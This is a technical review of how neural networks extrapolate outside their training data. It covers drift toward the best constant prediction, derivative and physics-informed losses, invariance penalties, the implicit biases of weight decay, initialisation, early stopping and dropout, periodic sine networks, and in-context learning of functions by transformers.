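The constant prediction with the lowest average training loss is the mean of the labels for squared error and the median for absolute error. If the labels are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 20, the mean is 5 and the median is 1. Predicting 5 gives an average squared error of 56.4, compared with 72.4 for predicting 1, while the average absolute error is 6 for predicting 5 and 4 for predicting 1. Some networks predict a normal distribution instead of a single number, and their best constant prediction for these labels has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy (the negative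 logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), the best constant prediction is the share of each class in the training data.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of networks with many inputs tend to drift towards this constant as the inputs become less like the training data. They did not test absolute error, but if the pattern holds for it, switching from squared error to absolute error would move the distant predictions in the example from about 5 to about 1. A network trained with either loss could still fit the training data perfectly.

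The experiments covered eight datasets of images and text and three losses: cross-entropy, squared error and the Gaussian likelihood. The test inputs included sketches of objects that appeared only in photographs during training, skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The score was the average probability that this classifier assigned to the right answer on the test set. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly distinguishable.

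The predictions were generally closer to the best constant when this score was higher. The reviews are weaker evidence than the rest, because the test set contained only reviews the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident on inputs they misclassify, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

A simpler explanation is also possible for classifiers. If all of a classifier's scores shrink towards zero, softmax gives every class the same probability, which is the best constant prediction when the classes are equally common. The Gaussian networks are evidence against this explanation because the spread they predicted grew as the inputs became less familiar.

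### Shrinking features

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output, φ, by a weight matrix W and adds offsets b. For training inputs, φ lies mostly in the few directions that W responds to. For an unfamiliar input, φ lies partly outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller. The signal shrinks further with each layer until the offsets largely determine the output.

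In experiments on rotated digits and noisy photographs, the size of Wφ in the later layers fell steadily as the rotation or noise increased. If the features in a late layer were exactly zero, the networks' output would be close to the best constant.

A single linear layer trained with squared error shows why the offsets might have this value. Its best offset is the mean label minus the product of the weights and the mean features, so if the features average zero over the training data, the offset equals the mean label. ReLU features are never negative and rarely average zero, so this argument doesn't guarantee the match in real networks, which is an empirical finding.

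The theory covers deep ReLU classifiers without offsets. If the network is deep and wide enough, gradient descent with very small steps produces layers that each respond almost entirely to a single direction, and features outside that direction produce very little output. If the last layer has an offset, the offset's value is proportional to the sum of the labels (−1 or 1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The offset approximates the best constant prediction only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

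The pattern also has exceptions. Adversarial images, altered slightly to cause mistakes, produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and their predictions were farther from the constant. In a network that estimated age from faces, predictions moved towards the constant for blurred images but away from it for images with impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels). The network predicted higher ages for the noisy faces, perhaps because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

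### Straight lines and constants

In the one-input experiments, the networks did not fall back to the best constant prediction. For x² between −3 and 3, that constant is 3 under squared error and 2.25 under absolute error. The ReLU and sigmoid networks described earlier were trained on that range, and outside it both predicted values far above these constants.

When a network has only one input, x can only move farther along the same line, which makes the active ReLU units' outputs larger. Rotating or restyling an image changes the pattern of pixel values but keeps each value within its usual limits, so the features can shrink. In a ReLU network without offsets, doubling the input doubles the output. Hein and colleagues multiplied all the pixel values by a growing factor, and their classifiers' confidence approached 100%. Kang and colleagues' theory excludes such scaling by restricting every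 input to within a distance of 1 from the origin.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that both results are correct in their own settings. They attribute the constant to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and softmax, whose probabilities cannot exceed 1. But bounded outputs do not explain the constant on their own, since a probability near 1 is usually far from the best constant. Normalisation is not necessary either, because Kang and colleagues found that features shrank similarly in networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. Batch normalisation also does not bound the output, because after training it only rescales signals by fixed amounts.

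Ziomek and colleagues suggest a geometric reason why having many inputs matters. In very high dimensions, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size, so the prediction, which is a weighted sum of kernel values, is nearly constant too. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and two random directions in a space of that size are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. This argument does not show that the constant is the best one to predict, and real images are far from random directions.

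The evidence so far suggests the following pattern:

| Network | Change in the input | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU regression, one input | Farther along the line | Straight line |
| The same with layer normalisation | Farther along the line | Levels off, not necessarily at the best constant |
| Image or text network | New style, blur, rotation or new authors | Usually towards the best constant |
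| ReLU image classifier | All pixel values multiplied | Towards 100% confidence |
| Image network | Adversarial changes, or impulse noise on faces | Away from the best constant |

Levelling off can improve predictions on real data. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a measure of how much two protein structures differ, using nine protein features. The training proteins had a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the test proteins were larger. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, and those without it explained 31%. Inside the training range, the figures were about 60% and 58%. The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions, but errors grew with protein size in all the networks.

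### Choosing a cautious constant

If a network will fall back on the best constant, a designer can choose a loss whose constant is a safe answer. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, a system could name one of ten classes or abstain. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option. With equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

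0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

so a network that has fallen back on the constant will abstain.

On four image datasets, the reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier, which always named its most probable class, almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned more on unfamiliar ones.

This comparison favours the reward predictor because the standard classifier's decisions did not account for the penalty for mistakes. Naming a class is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds 0.8, and a classifier could also abstain below that threshold. Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available. Rocha and colleagues say that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than a steeply rising prediction because it arouses less suspicion.

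### Training on derivatives

*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proposes training a network on the target's derivatives as well as its values. With one input and first derivatives, the loss can be the average of

(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (f′(xᵢ) − y′ᵢ)²,

where y′ᵢ is the true slope at xᵢ. Derivatives are easy to obtain when the target is itself a network, as in distillation, which trains one network to imitate another.

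*Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Sobolev training gave lower errors on new inputs than standard training, especially when data were scarce. This result does not distinguish between new inputs inside and outside the training range.

A correct slope at the boundary helps a ReLU network only for a short distance, as the earlier parabola example showed. Second derivatives would not help, because the network's own second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bends, where it does not exist.

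Slopes can make it easier to choose between candidate functions. At x = π, the sine and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial differ by 0.007 in value but by 0.024 in slope. If a researcher can measure slopes as precisely as values, the slope distinguishes the two functions better there. But even derivatives of every order would not determine how the function continues outside the range, for the reason given earlier.

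### Adding a differential equation to the loss

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) has a known differential equation in its loss. If the equation is y″ + y = 0, the loss includes the average of

(f″(z) + f(z))²

over a set of chosen points z. These points need no labels, so the designer can place some of them outside the range of the labelled data. Points between π and 3π would favour the sine over its Taylor polynomial there, whichever of the two had produced the data. Aguilar and colleagues accordingly argue that such losses help when the assumed equation is right and do harm when it is wrong.

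Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied what happens beyond the last of these points. Their equations describe how a quantity u(x, t) changes over space and time. Such an equation, together with the starting state and the conditions at the edges of the region, normally determines u at all later times. But if the loss penalizes violations of the equation only up to t = 0.5, the network can violate it after that without increasing the loss.

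The networks had four layers of 50 tanh units and were trained on times from 0 to 0.5, then tested up to 1. All of them fitted almost perfectly inside the training range. Outside it, they remained fairly accurate on a diffusion equation and a diffusion–reaction equation. They did much worse on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a viscous fluid, and on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes the separation of two phases of a material. In one comparison on Burgers' equation, the error rose from 0.003 to 0.526.

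In all four cases, the error and the amount by which the network violated the equation both grew exponentially with time beyond the boundary. Once the fit inside the range was good, more layers, units, samples or training made no apparent difference. Replacing tanh with sine units also made no apparent difference.

Fesser and colleagues looked for the cause by breaking the solution at each moment into waves across space. In the two diffusion problems, the same waves were present throughout and shrank together. In the Burgers' and Allen–Cahn solutions, the relative strengths of the waves changed over time, and the networks did not predict this change.

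Earlier work had suspected that the high-frequency waves were to blame. To test this, Fesser and colleagues constructed an equation with the solution

u(x, t) = e⁻ᵗ (sin x + sin(2x)/2 + … + sin(Kx)/K).

Larger networks extrapolated it well even with K = 20. An input transformation designed to help with high frequencies did not reduce the error on Burgers' equation.

The short test range may partly explain the successes. In the constructed solution, only the factor e⁻ᵗ changes over time, and it falls from 0.61 at t = 0.5 to 0.37 at t = 1. Even a tangent drawn at t = 0.5 would reach 0.30 at t = 1. Errors grew when the waves shrank faster, as we would expect if the network were extending the curve in a nearly straight line. Four standard equations are also a small sample for concluding that shifting waves cause the failures.

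Fesser and colleagues reduced the error outside the training range by first training a network on related equations. They trained it on Burgers' equation with three viscosities, then retrained only its last layer for a fourth. When the first stage covered times up to 0.5, the out-of-range error was on average 51% lower than with training from scratch. When it covered times up to 1, the error was 82% lower, but the network had then already trained on similar equations over the test period. Both versions fit worse inside the range, where the average loss rose from 0.002 to 0.083 with the shorter first stage and to 0.033 with the longer one.

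### Several training ranges

Data from several sources, such as different hospitals, can help determine which inputs a network relies on. Machine learning researchers call these sources *environments*. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features of the input from which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) illustrates this principle with a regression on two inputs, only one of which has a stable relationship with the target. For example, suppose X₁ has variance s, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. Everything has mean zero, and s is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The best predictions of Y, with their mean squared errors, are:

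| Inputs used | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ (0.8) |
| X₁ only | X₁ (1) | X₁ (4) |
| X₂ only | 0.67X₂ (0.67) | 0.89X₂ (0.89) |

Ordinary regression on equal amounts of data from both environments gives 0.29X₁ + 0.71X₂. If a faulty instrument later raises X₂ by 10, this prediction rises by 7.1 although Y has not changed. Predicting from X₁ alone avoids the problem but gives a larger error in both training environments.

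The usual form of IRM multiplies the predictions by a number α and penalises the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to α, at α = 1. In the toy model of *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), the penalty for one feature with coefficient β is the average over environments of

(qβ² − cβ)².

With squared loss, the penalty is zero if β = c/q in every environment, where q is the average of the squared feature and c is the average product of the feature and the target. This ratio is 1 in both environments for X₁, but for X₂ it is 0.67 in one and 0.89 in the other. When both inputs are available, the only linear predictors with no penalty are X₁ itself and zero, and X₁ has the lower ordinary loss. With a single environment, the best ordinary regression also has no penalty, so IRM gives no reason to drop X₂.

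Risk extrapolation (REx) instead penalises differences between the environments' losses. In this example it would favour the wrong input, X₂. The prediction Y = X₂ gives an error of 1 in both environments and so incurs no penalty, while Y = X₁ gives errors of 1 and 4. REx therefore works poorly when the environments differ in how noisy the target is.

Both methods depend on suitable environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes invariance as a natural aim when the environments change accidental correlations but preserve the causal rule. It also notes that in large networks the penalty is only one bias among many. *Against All Likelihood* points out that researchers observe only some of the possible environments and have limited data from each.

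These penalties do little to determine how a function of one input continues beyond the training range. If one environment covers −π to 0 and another covers 0 to π, the sine and its Taylor polynomial both fit each environment almost perfectly, so neither incurs much penalty. A third range farther out would distinguish them, but those examples would also help ordinary training.

The regression example is a calculation with known variances, and a trained network may not find the stable predictor as exactly. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested IRM on text classifiers, using actors' names as a misleading cue. All five penalty strengths reduced reliance on the names compared with ordinary training, but the stronger penalties also reduced accuracy. For positive examples, the strongest penalty reversed the effect of the names instead of removing it.

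## How regularisation, initialisation and training time select the continuation

When several functions fit the training data equally well, the one the network learns depends on whether the designer penalises large weights, how large the weights are at the start, and when training stops.

Two idealised networks pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) but predict different values at x = 5. A ReLU network with very slight weight decay predicts 4, while a wide network without weight decay, whose input weights start out large, predicts 4.75.

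### Weight decay and total bending

A hidden unit a·max(0, wx + b) changes the slope of the output by a|w| at its bend. Doubling w and b while halving a leaves the function unchanged, so many settings of the weights give the same unit. Weight decay adds a penalty of ½(a² + w²), which is lowest among these settings when |a| = |w|. The penalty then equals |aw|, the size of the slope change, so keeping the weights small limits how much the output bends.

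Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, made this precise for networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many units as needed. If the penalty covers the weights but not the offsets, the lowest cost of representing a function f is

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral measures total bending over the whole real line. For a function made of straight pieces, it is the sum of the sizes of the slope changes. The second term uses the final slopes on the far left and far right. It is needed because the integral is zero for a straight line such as 2x, even though a network still has to build that line out of ReLU units, for example as 2max(0, x) − 2max(0, −x).

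The average slope is 0 between the first two of the three points and 1 between the last two, so the slope of any fit must change by at least 1 in total. The slope of max(0, x − 1) changes by exactly 1, and a network needs only one unit to represent this function. Both terms of the formula equal 1 for this fit, and the formula gives a larger value for every other fit. Beyond the data, the function continues with slope 1 and reaches 4 at x = 5.

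With more points, several fits can share the lowest cost. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points with a very small penalty. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they learned different curves. Where the data keep curving in the same direction, a network can change slope gradually or all at once with the same total cost.

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, proved that these ties affect only the middle of the data. He studied networks that fit every point exactly with the smallest possible weights and include a linear term, αx + β, that is exempt from the weight penalty. At each end, every such network follows the straight line through the two outermost points and continues along it indefinitely.

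He also showed that these networks are never steeper than the steepest part of the target. Therefore, if the target's slope never exceeds L, the error at a distance u beyond the last noiseless training point is at most 2L·u. This is twice the worst case for a constant continuation, because the network and the target could slope in opposite directions.

Relying on the last two points makes the continuation sensitive to noise. If those points are 0.01 apart and their measurements are each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the slope is off by 2. The prediction five units further on is then off by about 10.

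### When weight decay does not give a straight continuation

Hanin's result depends on the free linear term, which ordinary networks lack. Adding the line y = x to the three points gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3), and the segments between them have slopes of 1 and 2. With a free linear term, the least-bending fit continues with slope 2 and reaches 9 at x = 5.

Without that term, the straight continuation has final slopes of 1 and 2, so the formula gives it a penalty of 3. A fit that flattens on the left, or bends down to slope 1 on the right, has a penalty of only 2. The fits with the lowest penalty predict anything from 6 to 9 at x = 5. Simply adding a straight line to the target can therefore change how an ordinary network extrapolates.

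The strength of the penalty matters too. Suppose straight lines are free and a network minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times its total bending. On the original three points, the prediction at x = 5 is

4 − 5λ, for λ up to 1/3.

At λ = 0.1 the prediction is 3.5 and the network no longer fits the points exactly. At λ = 1/3 the bend has disappeared, leaving the ordinary regression line, which predicts 2.33. In a network without a free linear term, a strong enough penalty also flattens the line. The network then predicts 1/3 everywhere, the mean label and the best constant prediction for squared error.

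Some forms of weight decay also penalise the biases. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) shows that this multiplies the penalty on a slope change at x by √(1 + x²). A slope change at x = 10 is therefore penalised about seven times as much as the same change at x = 1. This factor makes the fit with the smallest penalty unique and favours fits with few slope changes, at least when straight lines are not penalised. On the three points, the fit with the smallest penalty is still max(0, x − 1).

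These theorems identify the function that fits the data with the smallest weight penalty, but gradient descent may not find it. Hanin considers it plausible that training with a gradually vanishing penalty would find it, but leaves the question open. He also cites a result that adding random noise to the labels during training favours the same fits, so weight decay may not be the only way to get them.

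In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) extended the weight-norm formula to functions of several inputs. Their version replaces total bending with a more complicated measure that combines the function's derivatives with its integrals over flat slices of the input space.

### The scale of the starting weights

Gradient descent favours some fits over others even without weight decay. A step changes a unit's output weight a in proportion to wx + b, and its input weight w and offset b in proportion to a. If w and b start large and a starts small, training mainly changes a, and the unit's bend, at x = −b/w, hardly moves. If a is much larger than w and b, the bend moves easily.

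Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, showed that the quantity

a² − w² − b²

stays constant for each unit when the gradient steps are infinitely small. The starting imbalance therefore lasts throughout training. When this quantity is very negative, the network is in the *kernel regime*, which resembles the fixed-kernel case described earlier. When it is very positive, the network is in the *adaptive regime*. The bends then gather at some of the training points, and the fit consists of straight pieces between them.

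In the kernel regime, the network is a weighted sum of almost fixed functions. Gradient descent that starts with output weights near zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. With infinitely many evenly spread bends, this amounts to minimising

∫f″(x)² dx.

Squaring f″ penalises sharp turns. Spreading a slope change of 1 evenly over a width h gives a penalty of 1/h, so a corner would have an infinite penalty. The fit with the smallest penalty is a *natural cubic spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that continues in straight lines beyond the outermost points.

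For the three points, the spline's second derivative rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1, then falls linearly back to 0 at x = 2. The slope is −0.25 to the left of the points and 1.25 to their right, so the prediction at x = 5 is 1 + 3 × 1.25 = 4.75. The total bending is 1.5, compared with 1 for the least-bending fit. At x = −3, the spline gives 0.75 and the least-bending fit gives 0.

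The theorem of Williams and colleagues that gives a cubic spline assumes that the network has infinitely many units and that only the output weights are trained, starting near zero. It also assumes that the starting offsets follow a uniform distribution for each value of the input weight. Normally distributed starting weights give a different curve. The spline formula also doesn't penalise straight lines, although a real network has to build them from its units.

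A uniform initialisation spreads the bends evenly only near zero. According to *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020), if w is drawn uniformly between −A and A and b uniformly between −B and B, the density of bends is constant up to a distance of B/A from zero and then falls as 1/x². With A = B = 1, which Williams and colleagues give as the default in the software package PyTorch, the even region ends at x = 1. The third point, at x = 2, lies outside this region, so the prediction would not be exactly 4.75.

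Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, showed that a trained network with n units differs from the ideal fit by order 1/√n. In their version, training minimises the curvature of the difference between the final function and the starting one, with a weighting that depends on the initialisation. Irregularities in the starting function therefore partly survive, including those beyond the training range.

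*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* tests the effect of initialisation by comparing a network that has a deliberately spiky starting function with one that has a standard, nearly flat one. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the network with the spiky start had much higher error on new inputs.

### How closely real networks follow the two ideals

The same paper measured the effect of scale by multiplying the starting input weights and offsets by a factor α and dividing the output weights by α, which leaves the starting function unchanged. Each network then trained on random points until its training loss was near zero. The table shows the mean absolute distance between the trained network and each ideal curve, averaged over five runs. Uniform initialisation here means evenly spread bends and a flat starting function, and standard initialisation means the He scheme,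 with normally distributed weights.

| Scale α | Uniform: distance to straight pieces | Uniform: distance to cubic spline | Standard: distance to straight pieces | Standard: distance to cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.199 | 0.134 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.209 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.034 | 0.115 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.030 | 0.161 | 0.056 |

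With uniform initialisation, the networks' outputs were nearly piecewise linear at α = 3 and close to the spline at α = 10 and above. At smaller scales, the bends gathered at only some of the training points, and the networks underfitted.

With standard initialisation, the networks came fairly close to the spline only at α = 100 and never close to straight pieces. At α = 1, the usual setting, they were far from both. An ordinary network could therefore predict something other than 4 or 4.75 in the three-point example, though both are useful reference points.

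Standard initialisation places few bends far from zero, and training moves them only slightly. On a sine, spreading the starting bends evenly over the training range reduced the test loss from 4.10 to 2.28. On the parabola x²/2, it made little difference (0.103 before and 0.112 after).

### Training time

Networks usually learn the slow variations in a target before the fast ones, a tendency known as *spectral bias*. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had up to ten times the amplitude.

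Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, explain this with the neural tangent kernel. When the kernel is fixed, the training error splits into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions. After a training time t, the error in each pattern has shrunk by a factor of about

e^(−μt),

where μ is the pattern's eigenvalue. Smooth patterns have larger eigenvalues, so their errors disappear sooner. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that the time needed to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency would take about a hundred times as long.

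*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) notes that the effect appears with plain gradient descent and also with quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to choose each step.

Stopping early therefore works much like a penalty on roughness, as *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) also observes, and it can change the continuation considerably. Suppose the target is x + 0.1 sin 20x and the training range is −π to π. A ReLU network that stops training after learning only the line x has a typical error of 0.07 within the range, and its error beyond the range never exceeds 0.1 if it continues along that line. If it trains until it fits the wave closely, it may leave the range with a slope near 3 instead of 1, because the wave adds 2 to the slope at the boundary. Its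 error three units beyond the range would then be about 6.

The second network fits the wave better, so it would have lower error on held-out data from inside the training range. Using that error to decide when to stop training would therefore select the worse continuation.

Stopping training early can also make extrapolation worse. If a network learns the overall trend of the three points before it learns the bend, stopping early could leave it close to the regression line, which gives 2.33 at x = 5. If the target is max(0, x − 1), the true value there is 4, and longer training would help.

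Rahaman and colleagues observed a benefit from early stopping inside the training range. They added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits and measured the error against the noise-free labels. On separate images, the error dipped early in training. In another experiment, the error on the training images was lowest after about 200 steps, then rose as the network learned the noise. They did not test the continuation, so the effect of stopping time there is inferred from what the network has learned by each stage.

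### Dropout

For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, if dropout switches off each unit with probability p during training and scales up the remaining outputs to compensate, its average effect is to add the penalty

p/(1 − p) × the sum over units of a² × the average of max(0, wx + b)²

to the loss, where the average is over the training inputs. Increasing p from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the first factor from 1 to 2.33.

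Dropout's penalty depends only on what each unit outputs at the training inputs, so it does not affect a unit that is off throughout the training range, such as max(0, x − 5) in the earlier example. Weight decay shrinks that unit's weights and can remove its bend beyond the data. The two methods can therefore produce different continuations even if they give similar fits inside the range.

*Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026) tested dropout on networks learning x² from two inputs, x and an irrelevant y, both between −1 and 1. The ReLU networks had 16 to 256 units and trained on 100 examples for 500,000 steps, with dropout rates of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. The error was lowest without dropout, but with dropout the units partly aligned with the x direction, so they depended less on y.

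That alignment might help when y leaves its training range, since the network's prediction should then change less. The experiment did not test this, because it measured errors only inside that range. Haq's dropout network extrapolated a sine much worse than an ensemble of ten networks, but the two differ in more than dropout, so the comparison does not isolate dropout's effect.

### A penalty that selects a few frequencies

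Robin, Scaman and Lelarge (2023), in *Periodic signal recovery with regularized sine neural networks*, did compare penalties outside the training range. They wanted a network to continue a periodic signal without being told its period. The network computes a sum of waves,

a₁sin(ω₁x) + b₁cos(ω₁x) + … + aₘsin(ωₘx) + bₘcos(ωₘx),

and training adjusts both the frequencies ω and the amplitudes a and b.

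Extrapolating a periodic signal provably has a unique answer if the signal is continuous and the data cover at least two periods. Suppose the training range runs from 0 to R and the true period is T. If a candidate has a period of at most R/2 but does not repeat every T, it must take different values at some two points in the range that are T apart. The true signal has the same value at both points, so the candidate is wrong at one or both. Data covering only one period can leave several possible continuations.

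One reason a sine network can fit the data without finding the periodic answer is that its starting frequencies may be too far from the right ones, as described earlier. Robin and colleagues therefore spaced the starting frequencies π/R apart. With R = 10, the spacing is 0.31, so every frequency in the grid's range is within 0.16 of some unit's starting frequency. By the earlier approximation for fitting a single wave, a unit has to start within about 0.9 of the right frequency, so the grid is fine enough.

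Inside the training range, many waves with slightly different frequencies can add up to nearly the same function as a single wave. Gradient descent favours such mixtures because they have a smaller sum of squared amplitudes. One wave with amplitude 1 has a sum of 1, while ten waves with amplitude 0.1 have a sum of 0.1. Outside the range, the waves drift out of phase and their sum no longer matches the signal. As the starting frequencies get closer together, the learned function approaches one that follows the signal inside the range and is zero outside it.

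To prevent this, Robin and colleagues added the penalty

−(e^(−r₁) + e^(−r₂) + … + e^(−rₘ)), where rᵢ = √(aᵢ² + bᵢ²).

The amplitude rᵢ does not depend on where a wave starts in its cycle, so the penalty does not favour any particular phase. Suppose two units have the same frequency and a combined amplitude of 2. Dividing the amplitude equally gives a penalty of −0.74, while giving it all to one unit lowers the penalty to −1.14. A penalty of r₁ + r₂ would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour a single wave.

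The penalty is non-convex, so averaging two good solutions can give a worse one. Its weight decays exponentially during training, so it steers the network towards a few frequencies early on and later leaves the network free to fit the data exactly.

In the main test, the networks trained on 1,000 noiseless examples of cos(2x + π/12) between 0 and 10, a little over three periods. The standard ReLU, tanh, Snake and new sine networks all fitted the training data reasonably well. Outside the training range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line. Far from that range, the sine network was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the others, and its predictions remained accurate beyond 100 periods.

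That accuracy requires a very precise frequency. After 100 periods, or about 314 units of x, a frequency error of 0.0003 shifts the wave by about 0.1 radians. With the regular starting frequencies but no penalty, the training error was very low but the long-distance error remained high. A penalty on the sum of the amplitudes reduced the number of active waves but still left nearly identical ones that interfered with each other.

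The comparison with Snake was less fair. Snake's parameter a was 27.5, which is within the range its designers recommend for periodic tasks but gives the activation a frequency of 55, compared with 2 for the target. A better choice of a might have improved Snake's result.

A more complicated signal, made of 25 waves at multiples of the same frequency, was harder to extrapolate. The sine network still did best, but the frequencies it learned were not exact multiples of a single frequency. This mismatch had little effect over the first few periods, then caused a growing error at greater distances.

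Robin and colleagues also used the network to estimate frequencies from noisy data. Each estimate took about 13 minutes with 100 examples and 20 minutes with 1,000, while a standard method that searches for the strongest frequency took less than a second. They present the network as a counterexample for theorists and do not claim it is ready for realistic tasks.

The penalty works here because a periodic signal is simple when written as a sum of a few waves. Weight decay in a ReLU network instead penalises the total change in slope, which for sin x is 4 in every period and therefore infinite over the whole line. The total change in slope of |x| is only 2, but no finite sum of waves can follow |x| outside the training range. Regularisation selects a simpler continuation, which is correct only if the target is simple by the same measure.

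## Networks that learn a function from examples in the prompt

The networks described so far store one function in their weights, so they need new training to learn another. A network that uses *in-context learning* instead infers a function from examples in its input (the prompt), without changing its weights.

Most networks that learn a function from examples in the prompt are transformers. A transformer represents each item in a sequence as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other items into each list, and a small feedforward network then transforms every list separately.

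### Training on many functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions f(x) = w · x, where x is a list of 20 inputs and w a list of 20 coefficients. For each prompt they drew new coefficients and inputs from a standard normal distribution and arranged them in the sequence

x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), xₖ₊₁.

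The transformer had to predict f(xₖ₊₁), and training reduced its squared error at every position in the sequence. It trained on 32 million functions over 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. Garg and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the transformer on new functions.

Twenty noiseless examples determine the 20 coefficients, so from then on least squares, which picks the linear function with the smallest squared error on the examples, makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. It can't have done this by reusing a similar function from training, because even the closest of the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2.

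A network of this kind has two training ranges, one for inputs and one for functions, and a prompt can fall outside either.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Garg and colleagues multiplied either the coefficients or all the inputs in a prompt by a constant. The table gives the transformer's errors after 40 examples.

| Factor | Coefficients multiplied | Inputs multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
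| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Least squares would have no error in any of these cases. Tripling the coefficients and tripling the inputs both triple the outputs, but the error was about 20 times larger with tripled inputs than with tripled coefficients. The error therefore came mainly from the unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the outputs. When only the final input was scaled up, the error rose little for factors up to 2 and slowly beyond that.

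In another test, all the example inputs shared one pattern of signs, such as a positive first coordinate and a negative second one, while the final input could have any signs. The error after 40 examples was 0.004, higher than usual but still small. Xu and colleagues found that a ReLU network trained directly on such one-sided data generally gets the slope wrong for inputs with other signs. The transformer probably did better because all its training functions were linear, so it didn't have to learn from the prompt that the slope is constant.

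In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) found that all their small transformers had "boundary values" that limited where they worked. Wider training distributions moved these limits outwards but made the predictions less precise.

### Unfamiliar functions

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer of the same size on a mix of two classes of function. In one experiment, half the training prompts came from linear functions with 20 non-zero coefficients and half from linear functions with only two. Given 16 examples, the transformer did about as well on each class as one trained on that class alone. Transformers trained on only one of the classes did poorly on the other, although both are linear.

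The next experiment used a single input and mixed straight lines with waves of the form β cos(2πωx). The transformer predicted well when the examples came from a line or from a wave. When they came from a weighted sum of the two, its predictions were reasonable if one part dominated but erratic if both contributed substantially, even though it had trained on each part separately.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer worked on fairly rare frequencies but failed on the most extreme ones.

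A transformer trained on one class of functions tends to treat any other function as a member of that class. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained separate transformers on linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs, and small ReLU networks, then tested each one on the other two classes. With enough examples in the prompt, each transformer's error was close to that of a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent.

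Suppose a learner can fit only lines of the form wx and receives the values of x² at x = 1, 2 and 3. Least squares gives w = 36/14, or about 2.57, so the learner predicts 25.7 at x = 10 instead of 100. More examples from the same interval would change the slope, but its predictions would still follow a straight line.

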